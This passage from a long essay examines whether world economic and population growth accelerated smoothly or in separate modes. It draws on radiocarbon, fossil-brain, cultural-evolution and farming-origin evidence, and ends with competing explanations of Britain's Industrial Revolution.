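Garfinkel therefore fitted the equation to population estimates beginning in 10,000 BC, adding later dates one at a time. The exponent was not clearly above zero until about 1750. For data up to 1700, its likely range was about −0.2 to 0.5. When he gave longer intervals more weight, the exponent was above zero for most of the record, but mainly because of the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BC, which covers the beginning of farming. Without that interval, there was again no clear sign of acceleration until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

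He concluded that there was very little evidence for a long hyperbolic trend, and that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fitted the data at least as well. He did not claim to have shown that growth was steady before then. Because the figures are so poor, he thinks we know little about how growth behaved before modern times.

The article first defined hyperbolic growth as a growth rate that rises in proportion to the size of the economy, which means an exponent of one. Roodman objected that what matters is whether the exponent is above zero, because any positive exponent makes growth accelerate and eventually explode. Starting from the 2019 growth rate, the simple equation reaches infinity in about 27 years with an exponent of one, 50 years with 0.55 and 270 years with 0.1. Garfinkel called the criticism completely valid. He had begun by testing for an exponent of one and had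 only partly rewritten the article.

The correction weakens his result. A range of −0.2 to 0.5 rules out the proportional growth of Kremer's simple model, but it includes many values that still imply explosive growth. The top of the range is just below Roodman's estimate of 0.55, and the difference is within that estimate's standard error. The data before 1700 are compatible both with steady growth and with an acceleration only slightly weaker than Roodman's.

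Christiano explained why the evidence for acceleration can depend on one or two population estimates. In the standard estimates, population grew about fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. If it had always grown at that rate, it would have increased 13,000-fold in the 10,000 years before AD 1. The actual increase was about 40-fold, so growth must have sped up at some point. But if the population in AD 1 was larger than we think and only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold increase. That is not far from 40-fold, so most of the apparent acceleration disappears. HYDE's margin of error for AD 1 is easily wide enough to allow this.

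Christiano still thought continuous acceleration was the simpler hypothesis, because three separate exponential modes need more adjustable numbers. He suspected that people take separate modes seriously mainly because they have always heard of an agricultural and an industrial revolution, and thought the better data since 1500 show continuous acceleration. Garfinkel replied that those centuries include an unusual event, the arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas, which let people in Europe and China farm land that had been of little use. He also saw no reason why a transition lasting several centuries should look like two exponential curves added together. *A note on historical economic growth*, a Cold Takes post on the same debate, calls the record a reasonable though ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

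### What better data could decide

Archaeologists can estimate past populations without the old tables by radiocarbon-dating charcoal, human remains and other deposits, and counting how many come from each century. They correct for the fact that older material is more likely to have disappeared. In many regions the curves show a sudden surge, which researchers often attribute to the start of intensive farming, followed by a long period of little growth or even decline.

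If these curves are right, they count against both smooth acceleration and Hanson's steady modes. The farming era's doubling time of 900 years would be an average of surges and stalls in different places, and possibly no population grew at that rate for long. Garfinkel considers something like this the most likely alternative to hyperbolic growth. He imagines irregular growth in each era, with a rough upper limit on its speed.

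The method has serious weaknesses. People who settle down and start farming leave different remains, so a rise in the number of deposits may reflect a new way of life as well as a larger population. Christiano also suspected that researchers date the start of intensive farming by looking for the surge, which would make farming seem to explain every surge. Garfinkel was not sure that researchers avoid this, and he thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the curves are almost useless for answering the question.

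A reliable population figure for one early date would help a good deal in distinguishing steady growth from accelerating growth. The usual estimates are 5 million people in 5000 BC and 170 million in AD 1. If growth was steady between those dates, about 20 million people were alive in 3000 BC, compared with only about 11 million if it accelerated with an exponent of 0.55. An estimate for 3000 BC accurate to within a quarter would favour one over the other if the 5000 BC and AD 1 figures are about right, though plagues and good harvests could obscure the difference.

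Regional records could also provide more cases. Roodman found existing estimates for the Americas and Africa too sparse to model separately, and Eurasia dominates the world total. But people took up farming independently in several parts of the world. If archaeologists dated the start of farming in each region from seeds and animal bones, without looking at the population curve, they could measure how much growth sped up afterwards. Similar speed-ups in unconnected regions would show that farming had a characteristic effect on growth. If the speed-ups instead ranged from fivefold to a thousandfold, the worldwide figure of about 250 would be an accident of averaging, and its resemblance to the jump for industry would need no explanation.

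## Evidence on animal brains and human culture

People took up farming independently in several places, but only one branch of the primates evolved very large brains and elaborate culture, so researchers have no separate cases of this change to compare. They have to use fossils, old tools and genes to find out whether growth had the pace and timing that each explanation requires.

### Whether animal brains grew steadily

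Hanson took his figures for brains from *Exponential evolution*, a 1983 paper by the palaeontologist Dale Russell about intelligent life on other planets. Russell gave doubling times of 70 million years for body mass and 50 million for relative brain size. Hanson added two-thirds of the growth rate for body mass to the growth rate for relative brain size. In doublings per million years, that is 1/50 + (2/3)(1/70), or about 0.0295, which gives a doubling time of 34 million years for the largest brain.

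Later work on body size roughly agrees with Russell's average but gives little support to the idea that growth was steady. Stanford News (2015) reported that the mean size of marine animals had increased 150-fold over 542 million years, or an average of one doubling every 75 million years. The mean rose because groups that were already large early on diversified more than the others, not because every lineage grew larger.

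*Two-phase increase in the maximum size of life over 3.5 billion years* (Payne, Boyer and colleagues, 2008) studied the largest organisms of each period and found that maximum size rose in two steps, one with the first complex cells and the other with complex many-celled organisms. Both steps came with or soon after a rise in atmospheric oxygen. The second step lasted from about 600 million to 450 million years ago, so Russell's record starts in the middle of it.

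Growth was slower afterwards. A University of Waikato blog post on the same research reports that the largest animal has become only about 30 times bigger since the Ordovician period, which ended about 445 million years ago. That is about five doublings, or one every 90 million years. The abstract of *The Evolution of Maximum Body Size of Terrestrial Mammals* (2010), reprinted on the Helsinki blog bk club, also describes a burst in land mammals' maximum size, with near-exponential growth after the dinosaurs died out and almost none in the last 40 million years.

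These corrections barely change Hanson's number. If body size doubled every 90 million years, the largest brain would double every 36 million years instead of 34 million, because most of the growth comes from relative brain size. But Hanson's argument also requires steady growth. Rospars (2013), in *Trends in the evolution of life, brains and intelligence*, concludes that the trend towards larger brains is real and general. He was answering biologists who think intelligent life elsewhere is extremely unlikely, and an upward trend is enough for that purpose even if it is unsteady.

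The largest brain is also an odd thing to measure. Today it belongs to the sperm whale and is about six times as heavy as ours, but whales did nothing to bring about the large-brained land animal that Hanson's economy needed. A bigger brain in one lineage doesn't help other lineages evolve bigger brains, whereas an economy's output this year helps to produce next year's.

The maximum brain size can rise even if nothing favours larger brains. If brain size in every lineage is as likely to shrink as to grow, sizes spread out over time, so the largest brain gets larger while the typical one stays the same.

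### Brain growth in our own lineage

Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined 14 earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils covering 3.2 million years. The fossils are from hominins, the species on our side of the split from chimpanzees. His fitted line for brain volume rises from about 370 cubic centimetres to about 1,400, doubling every 1.7 million years.

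| What grew | Period | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of the largest animal | Last 550 million years | 70 million years | Russell |
| Mean size of marine animals | Last 542 million years | 75 million years | Stanford News |
| Size of the largest animal | Since the Ordovician | About 90 million years | University of Waikato |
| Largest brain | Last 550 million years | 34 million years | Hanson |
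| Hominin brains | Last 3.2 million years | 1.7 million years | Gingerich |
| Forager population | From 2 million years ago to farming | 224,000 years | Hanson |

Hominin brains thus grew about 20 times faster than the largest animal brain did. Placing hominin brain growth between Hanson's first two modes splits his 150-fold speed-up into a 20-fold one followed by a roughly 7-fold one. The 20-fold figure is somewhat biased, because we chose a fast-growing lineage with hindsight, but this lineage did produce the brain that Hanson's economy needed before it could begin.

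Brain growth within the lineage was uneven too. Gingerich grouped the fossils into periods of 100,000 years and found that brains grew between 2.0 and 1.5 million years ago and again between 700,000 and 10,000 years ago. Brain size changed little for a long period before each phase. If all the growth took place in these two phases, brain size doubled about every 600,000 years during them. The boundaries of the phases are uncertain by several hundred thousand years.

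In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) separated changes in brain size within each species from differences between species. They measured brain size relative to body mass in 285 fossils, and repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data and the family tree to allow for uncertain dates and relationships. Brains grew gradually within species, and faster in later species such as *Homo heidelbergensis* and our own than in early ones such as *Australopithecus africanus*. This contradicts the view that hominin brains grew in short bursts separated by long periods without change.

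Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Gingerich measured total brain volume along one broad lineage, so his series would show growth if a larger-brained species replaced a smaller-brained one. Püschel and colleagues had no matching body mass for 184 of their 285 fossils and filled the gaps by drawing at random from estimates for the same species. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023) criticizes gradual accounts more generally, tracing them to 1950, when the ornithologist Ernst Mayr argued that only one hominin species could have existed at a time. That criticism applies less to a study that used family trees with many branches.

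The doubling time was not constant in either study. If it shortened, as Püschel and colleagues found, brains and culture may have reinforced each other. Larger brains would have made skills easier to learn, and having more skills to learn would have made the ability to learn more valuable. The shortening that Püschel and colleagues found is consistent with this explanation, but they did not test it against other causes, such as climate. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (2019) also reports accelerating growth, and finds that the human brain is 3.4 times the size expected for a primate of our body mass.

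Natural selection could probably have enlarged hominin brains much faster than it did. Gingerich estimates that brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, about the same as biologists measure in living animals. The whole increase over 3.2 million years was about 13 standard deviations. If every change had been in the same direction, brains would have grown that much in fewer than 90 generations, or a little over 2,000 years. No population could keep that up, because it would run out of useful variation. Even so, long-term growth was more than a thousand times slower than these short-term changes, so how fast selection can alter a brain probably did not determine how fast brains grew.

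The benefit of a larger brain probably mattered more. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so its benefits have to make up for the extra food it requires. Püschel and colleagues also infer that selection for larger brains was stronger in some species and periods than in others. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution, because he assumed that selection was roughly constant.

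### Brains and accumulated skills

Larger brains cannot explain most of what people achieved later. Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours, and Püschel and colleagues found that Neanderthal brains grew faster than those of any other species they plotted. Yet *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) finds broad agreement that our species developed technology and symbols that Neanderthals lacked or used less, although archaeologists still argue about the details. In Gingerich's series, brain size declines slightly after the last ice age. Farming and industry therefore began among people whose brains were, if anything, slightly smaller than their ancestors' brains.

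The main alternative is cumulative culture, in which people learn skills from each other and improve them over generations. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who developed much of the theory, argue that people can live in so many environments mainly because they inherit techniques that no individual could have invented. A kayak, for example, needs a light frame, waterproof skins and seams that don't leak. A child who grows up among kayak builders can learn to make one, but an equally clever castaway would probably freeze or starve before working out how.

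Other animals also learn by watching. Young chimpanzees pick up nut-cracking from adults, but most of what they learn this way is simple enough for one animal to discover alone. Cumulative culture lets a group's abilities grow while its members' brains stay the same, and it also means a group can lose a skill without becoming less intelligent.

### How copying errors create a threshold

Henrich built a mathematical model of such losses to explain why Tasmanians gave up some of their techniques. Every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. A typical learner falls short by an amount a, but results vary, and b measures how widely. In a population of N learners, the skill of the best person changes in each generation by an average of:

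−a + b(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying, and the second is the gain from having many learners, since one of them may surpass the teacher by luck or by finding an improvement. Skill rises only if N, the number of learners, exceeds e^(a/b − 0.577). If a is six times b, the threshold is about 230 learners, and if a is seven times b, it is about 620. People therefore need a much larger population to maintain a skill that is slightly harder to copy.

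The equation also suggests that extra people bring less progress than Kremer assumed. If a is six times b, a population of 1,000 gains about 1.5b per generation and a population of a million gains about 8.4b. If each unit of skill also raises output by a fixed percentage, a thousandfold increase in population makes technology grow less than six times as fast, compared with a thousand times as fast in Kremer's model. But Henrich's equation covers only one skill, and a larger population can also practise more kinds of skill.

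In 2009, Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas adapted the model to a computer simulation of many groups that exchange migrants. Skill depends on how many people each group can learn from, which increases with population density and migration. If the threshold is 230 learners, a group of 50 on its own loses about 1.5b of skill per generation. Ten such groups that mix completely act like a population of 500 and gain about 0.8b. In the simulation, groups mixed only partially, and skilled and unskilled groups could coexist for long periods.

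Powell and his colleagues used the model to explain when art, ornaments, musical instruments and better hunting equipment appeared. In their abstract, which Hanson quotes in *Growth Mode Jump Example*, they date the appearance of these things in western Eurasia to about 45,000 years ago. Many of them had appeared in southern Africa about 45,000 years earlier, but had not lasted. Genetic estimates suggested that early Europeans then lived at about the same density as people in sub-Saharan Africa had when the new behaviour first appeared there.

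If population density caused the change, people did not need better brains to make it. This would explain why the change came more than 100,000 years after modern humans evolved, and why some regions lost the new skills before regaining them. But the comparison covers only a few large regions. Genetic estimates also give the size of a breeding population, which may differ greatly from the number of people who met and learned from each other.

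### Whether larger populations have better tools

In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Vaesen (2012) tested both models with more cautious assumptions about how skill varies and how well learners choose whom to copy. Henrich's model largely held up, but Powell's did not. Vaesen concluded that Powell's explanation of the Eurasian change deserves a fair amount of scepticism.

The assumption about skill matters because progress in these models depends on a few exceptional learners. Going from 50 learners to 500 raises the expected best result by about 1.8 standard deviations in the distribution Henrich used, but by only 0.8 in a bell curve. Extra people also help much less if children mostly copy their parents, however unskilled the parents are.

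Evidence from recent societies is mixed. In 2005, Mark Collard and his colleagues compared about 20 foraging peoples and found that population size did not predict how many tools they had or how complex the tools were. The risk of running out of food was a better predictor. Arctic hunters, for example, had small populations but some of the most elaborate equipment. But in 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found that among ten Pacific island societies, larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones.

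Henrich, Boyd and others reply that counting the members of one foraging people is the wrong test, because foragers also learn from their neighbours. An island's population is closer to the number of people who share ideas, which could explain why the Pacific societies fit the theory better. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test on foragers until someone measures how much contact they had with their neighbours. The Arctic case suggests that there is no fixed minimum population for complex technology, since people may copy much more carefully when their lives depend on it.

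### Why the population record shows no clear jump

Hanson saw no clear sign that population growth sped up sharply before farming. It should have done so when these skills spread if new abilities automatically produced a new growth mode.

The cultural change may have been too gradual to produce a sudden jump. According to *Ancient DNA and deep population structure in sub-Saharan African foragers* (2022), ornaments, bone tools and small stone blades were present in Africa before 50,000 years ago, and people were using them more consistently by about that time. They were nearly universal there by about 20,000 years ago, with regional differences. Archaeologists had long believed that modern behaviour appeared suddenly in Europe about 50,000 years ago. Larger or better-connected groups are one possible explanation for the increasing use in Africa.

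Some genetic evidence also points to growth before farming. Cox, Morales and colleagues (2009), in *Autosomal Resequence Data Reveal Late Stone Age Signals of Population Expansion*, compared DNA from about 184 people in seven populations with a simple model of two-phase growth. They found signs of expansion in the Late Stone Age among the ancestors of both foragers and farmers in sub-Saharan Africa. This suggests that new techniques helped foragers multiply, though it does not show that growth continued at a new, steady rate.

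A modest speed-up could easily be missing from Hanson's data. If the forager population had begun to grow ten times faster 50,000 years ago, doubling every 22,400 years, it would have increased only about 3.4-fold by the start of farming 40,000 years later. Hanson had no population estimate between 750,000 BC and 10,000 BC, so he could not have detected such a change.

A jump as large as Hanson's others is much harder to reconcile with population estimates. If there were 500,000 people 50,000 years ago and 4 million when farming began, the population doubled three times in 40,000 years. That is about 17 times as fast as Hanson's average for foragers. Even if there were only 10,000 people at the start, growth could have sped up only 48-fold, compared with about 250-fold in the later transition to farming and 60-fold in the transition to industry.

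New skills may have raised the population without changing its long-run growth rate. As with Howes's tractors, a better net stops adding to growth once everyone has one, and good hunters can wipe out the animals they depend on. Beads and flutes may have helped groups stay in touch without directly producing more food.

### Consequences for the four explanations

The new skills are a problem for Hanson's explanation. He dates the start of the forager mode to about 2 million years ago. The best-studied candidate for a threshold in sharing skills came between 90,000 and 45,000 years ago, during that mode, and did not start a new one. Better sharing was not enough by itself to speed up growth, though it may have been necessary, and farming may have depended on skills that foragers had built up.

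The idea that growth feeds on itself fits hominins better than it fits other animals. A feedback loop between brains and skills would produce the accelerating brain growth seen in hominins, and Henrich's model explains why such a loop could stall in small populations. But the model also gives a reason to doubt that technology advances in proportion to the number of people.

Yudkowsky treats human culture as a new process of search, so his explanation fits the fact that skills kept improving after brains had stopped growing. He never accepted population as a measure of search, so the lack of a clear population jump does not count against his explanation, but he also cannot use population growth as evidence that culture made the search faster.

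The record of brain growth is the strongest evidence for separate causes. Brains grew unevenly, and far faster in our lineage than in animals generally. The supposed 150-fold speed-up is therefore almost no evidence of what a transition usually does, and any evidence for a cause common to Hanson's transitions has to come from the transitions to farming and industry.

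## Evidence on the start of farming

At least seven groups of foragers with no known contact with each other began farming between about 12,000 and 5,000 years ago. They lived in the Middle East, sub-Saharan Africa, north China, south China, the Andes, Mexico and eastern North America. If each group had started at a random time in the past 50,000 years, the chance that all seven would start within 7,000 years of each other would be about 1 in 20,000. Something must have made farming likely in many places at roughly the same time.

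Skeletons show that early farmers were shorter than foragers and had more joint disease. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Human transition from foraging to farming was a gradual co-evolution* (2013), the economist Samuel Bowles calculated that early farmers produced fewer calories per hour of work than foragers, although they got much more food from each hectare. Any explanation of the start of farming therefore has to account for why people took it up despite these disadvantages, and why nobody had done so earlier.

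### A climate stable enough for crops

Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) argue in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* that farming was impossible during the last ice age. The Pleistocene was the era of ice ages, and the Holocene is the warm period that began about 11,600 years ago. Greenland ice records much larger and faster temperature swings before the Holocene than during it, some lasting only a decade or two. Sea temperature off California varied by about 8°C between 60,000 and 18,000 years ago, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene. During the ice age, the air also held less carbon dioxide, so plants grew more slowly.

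Floods and droughts that now come once a century might then have come once a decade. People also need many generations to work out a healthy diet based on a few crops, and the climate would have changed before they finished.

Once the climate stabilised, competition between groups favoured farming. A group that gets more food from each hectare supports more people, who can then buy out, absorb or drive away their neighbours. Farming could therefore spread even if the average farmer was worse off than the average forager.

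The best evidence for this explanation is that people had the basic technology for processing plants at least 10,000 years before the Holocene, yet used plants only slightly more intensively in all that time. Richerson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether dryness, low carbon dioxide or unstable weather was the main obstacle to farming.

### Seasons and stored food

The economist Andrea Matranga (2024) argues in *The Ant and the Grasshopper* that people settled down before they knew how to farm. In this account, larger differences between seasons made foragers store food, and they then had to stay near their stores. Living in one place made it easier for them to learn to grow the plants they had been gathering.

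In his model, a band of foragers can forage on a hill and in a valley. The hill provides 1 + σ units of food in July and 1 − σ in December, where σ measures how seasonal the climate is. The valley provides nothing in July and 1 − σ + γ in December. A band that moves between them eats the most in total, but a band that settles on the hill can store its summer surplus and eat one unit in each season.

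Matranga assumes that an extra unit of food matters more to hungry people, and specifically that a band judges each way of life by multiplying together the food it eats in the two seasons. Moving is better as long as (1 + σ)(1 − σ + γ) is above one. If γ is 0.1 and σ is 0.2, a moving band eats 1.2 units in one season and 0.9 in the other, which multiply to 1.08, so it keeps moving. If σ rises to 0.5, it eats 1.5 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.9, so it does better to settle, although its total food falls from 2.1 units to 2. The switch comes when σ reaches about 0.37, so a gradual change in the seasons can suddenly change how people live.

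Slow changes in the Earth's tilt and orbit made the seasons stronger. By 12,000 years ago, sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere varied more between summer and winter than at any time in the previous 50,000 years. Matranga combined a simulation of past climates with the dates when farming began in different places. He estimates that where summer and winter temperatures differed by an average of 12°C, the chance of people inventing farming in any 500-year period was about 1 in 2,600. With a difference of 20°C, the chance rises to about 1 in 700.

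These estimates depend on only seven inventions. The effect of seasonal rainfall was also too uncertain to distinguish from zero, which is a problem because three of the seven origins, in the Sahel, Mexico and the Andes, are in places where the seasons differ mainly in rainfall. He tested four predictions for each region, and the archaeological record supports 22 of the 28. But in eastern North America people grew crops before they settled down, and in Mexico they began some farming before they settled or stored much food.

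Separate evidence comes from bones, which keep a mark called a Harris line when a child starves and then recovers. Foragers in the central Ohio Valley averaged 165 centimetres in height and had 11 lines each. Their farming descendants were about three centimetres shorter but had only four lines. The farmers seem to have eaten less on average but gone hungry less often, as the model predicts.

### Crowding, cold and property

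Mark Cohen argued in 1977 that population had built up slowly around the world until foraging could no longer feed everyone. Boserup's idea that crowding drives innovation fits this account. Richerson and colleagues object that populations grow too fast for such a slow build-up. People with modern abilities had lived for about 30,000 years before farming. Even at 0.04% a year, a population would grow about 160,000-fold in that time, so people must have felt population pressure long before farming began.

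The objection counts against a single worldwide build-up, but crowding could still have mattered in particular places. Archaeology's *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016) reports that Elic Weitzel and Brian Codding analyzed more than 3,500 radiocarbon dates. They found that the population of eastern North America nearly doubled about 6,900 years ago and kept growing rapidly until about 5,200 years ago, shortly before people there domesticated plants. This order fits Cohen's argument, though something else, such as a better climate, could have caused both the growth and the farming.

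*A model of long-term population growth* (Freeman, Gil and colleagues, 2024) shows how crowding could lead to repeated bursts of growth. In a simple version of the model, population grows at the rate r − p/K, where p is population and K measures how productive the land is. People adopt a new method when growth falls below some minimum. Suppose r is 25% per generation, K is 400 and the minimum is 10%. Growth falls to the minimum when the population reaches 60. If people then adopt a method that doubles K, growth recovers to 17.5% and falls back to 10% only when the population reaches 120. The process stops when people run out of known methods, so crowding leads to farming only among people who already know enough about plants.

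A sudden change in climate could also have caused the crowding. Gregory Dow, Clyde Reed and Nancy Olewiler proposed that populations grew while the climate was warming, and that a return to near-glacial conditions then drove people into the few places that were still hospitable, where crowding made growing food worthwhile. This cold period, the Younger Dryas, lasted from about 12,900 to 11,600 years ago. It could help explain why farming began in the Middle East, but most other regions started much later, without a comparable shock. About 15 similar reversals during the ice age had not led to farming.

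Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi studied a different obstacle to farming. A family gains little from sowing a field if custom entitles everyone else to share the harvest, but strict property rights do little for people who live on scattered wild food. In their model, farming and private property probably developed together, and only under narrow conditions. Farming requires enough people to respect the sower's claim to the crop.

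| Explanation | Outside trigger | What people needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Stable climate | End of the ice age | Enough skill with plants to build on |
| Stronger seasons | Changes in the Earth's tilt and orbit | Food that keeps, and a way to store it |
| Crowding | None | A large enough population and methods to adopt |
| Return of the cold | The Younger Dryas | A population that had grown while it was warm |
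| Farming with property | A milder climate may have helped | Enough people who respect property |

Hanson's idea that farming began only once people had built up enough skill fits most easily with the first and third explanations. In the first, however, people had much of the skill long before they farmed, and the change in climate determined when they could use it.

### Whether farming sped up growth

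*Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2015) found that foragers in what are now Wyoming and Colorado multiplied as fast as early farmers in Europe. The study estimated population changes from 7,900 radiocarbon dates by adding together the ranges of possible years for each date. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the foragers' numbers grew by an average of 0.041% a year, doubling about every 1,700 years. Published estimates for Australia, and for Europe during its shift to farming, were also about 0.04% a year.

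Europe and the Near East show much the same pattern over time. *Amplitude of travelling front as inferred from 14C* reports steady growth of about 0.034% a year there, with no lasting departure from the pre-farming trend. But for about 500 years, while farming spread across Europe, the number of radiocarbon dates was well above that trend.

These results cast serious doubt on the jump in Hanson's table, where the doubling time falls from 224,000 years for foragers to 909 years for farmers. The forager population of Wyoming and Colorado grew about 130 times as fast as his forager average, and a little over half as fast as his farmers. If these foragers are the right comparison, farming less than doubled the growth rate.

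These foragers may have grown in number unusually fast, since people had only recently settled the Americas and the climate was improving. Zahid and colleagues calculate that at their rate of 0.04% a year, the billion people alive in 1800 would descend from only a few individuals about 50,000 years earlier. So for most of the forager era, growth must have been much slower, or crashes must have cancelled it out.

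Radiocarbon dates may also understate growth among farmers. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* estimates that farming sites had between two and eight times as many people as forager sites, but the usual method gives every site the same weight. If population per site rose eightfold over 5,000 years, ignoring that rise would hide about 0.04 percentage points of growth a year. Adding this to the measured 0.04% would give almost exactly Hanson's rate for farmers. A twofold rise would add only about 0.014 points.

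Zahid and his colleagues checked their result against estimates of world population, which also give average growth of about 0.04% a year for most of the Holocene. But an average can hide changes in the growth rate, such as the jump around 5000 BC in Kremer's figures.

### Surges that average out

Cemeteries suggest that women had more children when farming began. The anthropologist Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel looked at skeletons of people who died at age 5 or older and measured the share who died before 20. When women have more children, young people make up more of the population and therefore more of the dead. By one estimate from such evidence, women had about two more births each after the change to farming.

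That increase could have made the population grow much faster. Zahid and colleagues calculate that foragers needed about 4.11 births per woman to grow by 0.04% a year, and that 4.15 would have doubled that rate. If death rates had stayed the same, two extra births per woman would have raised growth to about 1.5% a year, doubling the population roughly every 45 years. No population kept that up for long, so death rates must soon have risen almost as much as birth rates. Crowded villages, poorer diets and disease could all have contributed.

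Several regions show the expected surge in between. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* finds that cemeteries and radiocarbon dates both show major population growth when farming arrived in Europe, followed by widespread collapses. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports a marked rise in population in the central Mediterranean from about 8,100 years ago, with a peak 600 years later. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* finds that population growth on the Japanese island of Kyushu changed considerably about a century after rice farming began there.

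A population can surge like this and still grow slowly over the long run. Suppose it quadruples in 300 years, loses half its people and then stays level for 1,400 years. It has doubled in 1,700 years, an average growth rate of 0.04% a year, which is the same as that of the foragers of Wyoming and Colorado. During the surge it grew more than ten times as fast, so an archaeologist who studied only the first few centuries would see a revolution.

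Forager populations seem to have had growth surges too. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) note in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* that most of the recent foraging populations they compare grew by 1% to 2% a year. At 1%, a hundred people would become billions in less than 2,000 years. Tax records suggest that the Sámi of northern Scandinavia, who lived mainly by hunting and gathering in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, also grew by 1% to 3% a year in good times during that period. War or hunger later reduced their numbers.

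Tallavaara and Jørgensen tested whether radiocarbon dates would reveal such swings by simulating a population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years and drawing 5,000 dates from it. The resulting curve showed only the long-run average. They conclude that a figure like 0.04% measures how fast the land's capacity to feed people was rising, and that we can infer little from it about how fast people could multiply. They also argue that forager numbers can rise in the long run only if the land becomes more productive. If so, the changing climate may explain most of the growth in Wyoming and Colorado.

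Farmers could have doubled their numbers within a lifetime if they had had enough food, so Hanson's doubling time of 909 years for farmers is likewise roughly how long they took to double the food supply by clearing land and improving crops and methods. Farming might have raised the number of people the land could feed only once, as a better net would, and left later improvements coming as slowly as before, so the initial surge does not show that this process had sped up. Showing that farming began a new growth mode would require evidence that long-run growth after the first surge and collapse was faster than before farming.

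World population estimates suggest that population grew faster after farming began, at about 0.07% a year between 5000 BC and AD 1. The radiocarbon studies suggest that it did not, but much of their evidence predates the rise of large irrigated states in Egypt, Mesopotamia and China.

Lima et al. found that growth rates rose with population size during rapid expansions in several prehistoric societies, as they did during the Industrial Revolution. This supports the feedback explanation over a few generations. It doesn't show that the acceleration continued for thousands of years, because each expansion could have ended in a collapse.

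### Whether climate or accumulated skill set the date

The seven independent origins rule out any explanation that applies to only one region. Levine argues in *Can we solve the industrial revolution?* that the cause must have been absent everywhere before and then present in many places at once. He thinks the cause was seasonality. But accumulated skill could also meet this requirement. People had spread around the world with similar tools and abilities, so separate groups might have learned enough about plants to start farming at roughly the same time.

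The Younger Dryas allows a partial test of whether a lack of skill alone delayed farming, because the climate worsened while people kept much of what they knew. Before it, the Natufians of the eastern Mediterranean lived in settled villages and gathered wild wheat and barley. When the cold returned, they became more mobile again, and their successors domesticated the same plants after it ended. If only a lack of skill had been holding them back, the cold should not have reversed their progress. Some archaeologists believe, however, that the late Natufians first planted crops during the cold period because food was scarce. The order of events is still uncertain because radiocarbon dates are imprecise for the centuries around the end of that period.

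Evidence from an earlier warm period suggests that a good climate was not enough for farming to begin among people who had not yet developed the necessary skills. Some records indicate that the climate was stable for about 10,000 years, beginning around 127,000 years ago, though others show it varying a great deal. Archaeologists have found no sign of farming from that time, or of the tools that usually came before it.

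The Southern Hemisphere could help separate the two climate explanations, because the Holocene was more stable there too but the seasons did not become stronger. As Matranga predicts, nobody invented farming in the temperate parts of Australia, South Africa or Argentina. New Zealand, which he also mentions, is not evidence either way, since people did not reach it until about 700 years ago. Australia may instead have lacked farming because its small, isolated population did not have the necessary skill, as Kremer's model would suggest.

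Better dates for the first intensive use of seeds in each region would allow a stronger test of whether skill or climate determined when farming began. If skill did, the delay between intensive seed use and farming should be similar everywhere. The delay should instead be longest where intensive use began furthest before the Holocene if climate was the cause. A farming village from the middle of the ice age would refute both climate explanations.

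The evidence so far suggests that people needed both the skill and the right climate to start farming. This weakens the claim that growth itself triggered farming, but it hardly affects the number of doublings in Hanson's forager era. Recent ice ages have come roughly every 100,000 years. If foragers had acquired the necessary skill just too late for one warm period, their population would have grown by less than half a doubling before the next, at Hanson's average rate. An outside trigger could therefore have set the date when farming began to within a few thousand years, even if the growth of population and skill determined which warm period it began in.

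## Evidence on the Industrial Revolution

Farming began independently at least seven times, but the Industrial Revolution began only once, in Britain in the late eighteenth century. Levine points out that this leaves historians with a single case on which to test about a dozen explanations. Industry spread so quickly that no second case could arise. China, for example, could borrow British methods without having a revolution of its own. Researchers can still check whether each proposed cause came early enough, and compare the parts of England that industrialized with the parts that didn't.

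### The main explanations

The economic historian Joel Mokyr emphasizes useful knowledge, which, according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, he divides into propositional knowledge of why things work and prescriptive knowledge of how to make them work. A chemist who knows what boiling does to a brewer's mash has the first kind, and a brewer who knows how long to boil it has the second. Mokyr argues that lasting growth needs a continuing supply of both. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded him half of its 2025 economics prize for this work. His best evidence is the contact between craftsmen and scientists. For example, the ironmaster Henry Cort consulted the chemist Joseph Black while developing a cheaper way to make wrought iron.

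Robert Allen argues that Britain's high wages and cheap coal made it profitable to invent machines. Suppose a machine costs £20 a year to run and does the work of two people. It saves £10 a year where workers earn £15 a year, but loses £4 where they earn £8. His argument fits the many famous British inventions that saved labour or burned coal, including spinning machines, steam engines and furnaces that smelted iron with coke.

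In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz argues that the Yangzi delta, the richest part of China, was about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century, and that both were running short of land. In his account, England escaped this shortage because it had coal close to its workshops and could import cotton, sugar and timber from the Americas. He calculated that replacing Britain's imported cotton with wool in 1830 would have taken about 23 million acres of pasture, more than all of Britain's farmland.

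Douglass North and Barry Weingast focus on institutions. They think property became secure after the Glorious Revolution of 1688 because the Crown had to share power with Parliament and the courts. They note that the government could then borrow far more, at lower interest. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson add that Atlantic trade had already enriched a merchant class, which demanded these protections. They cite evidence that western Europe became more urban than other regions after about 1500.

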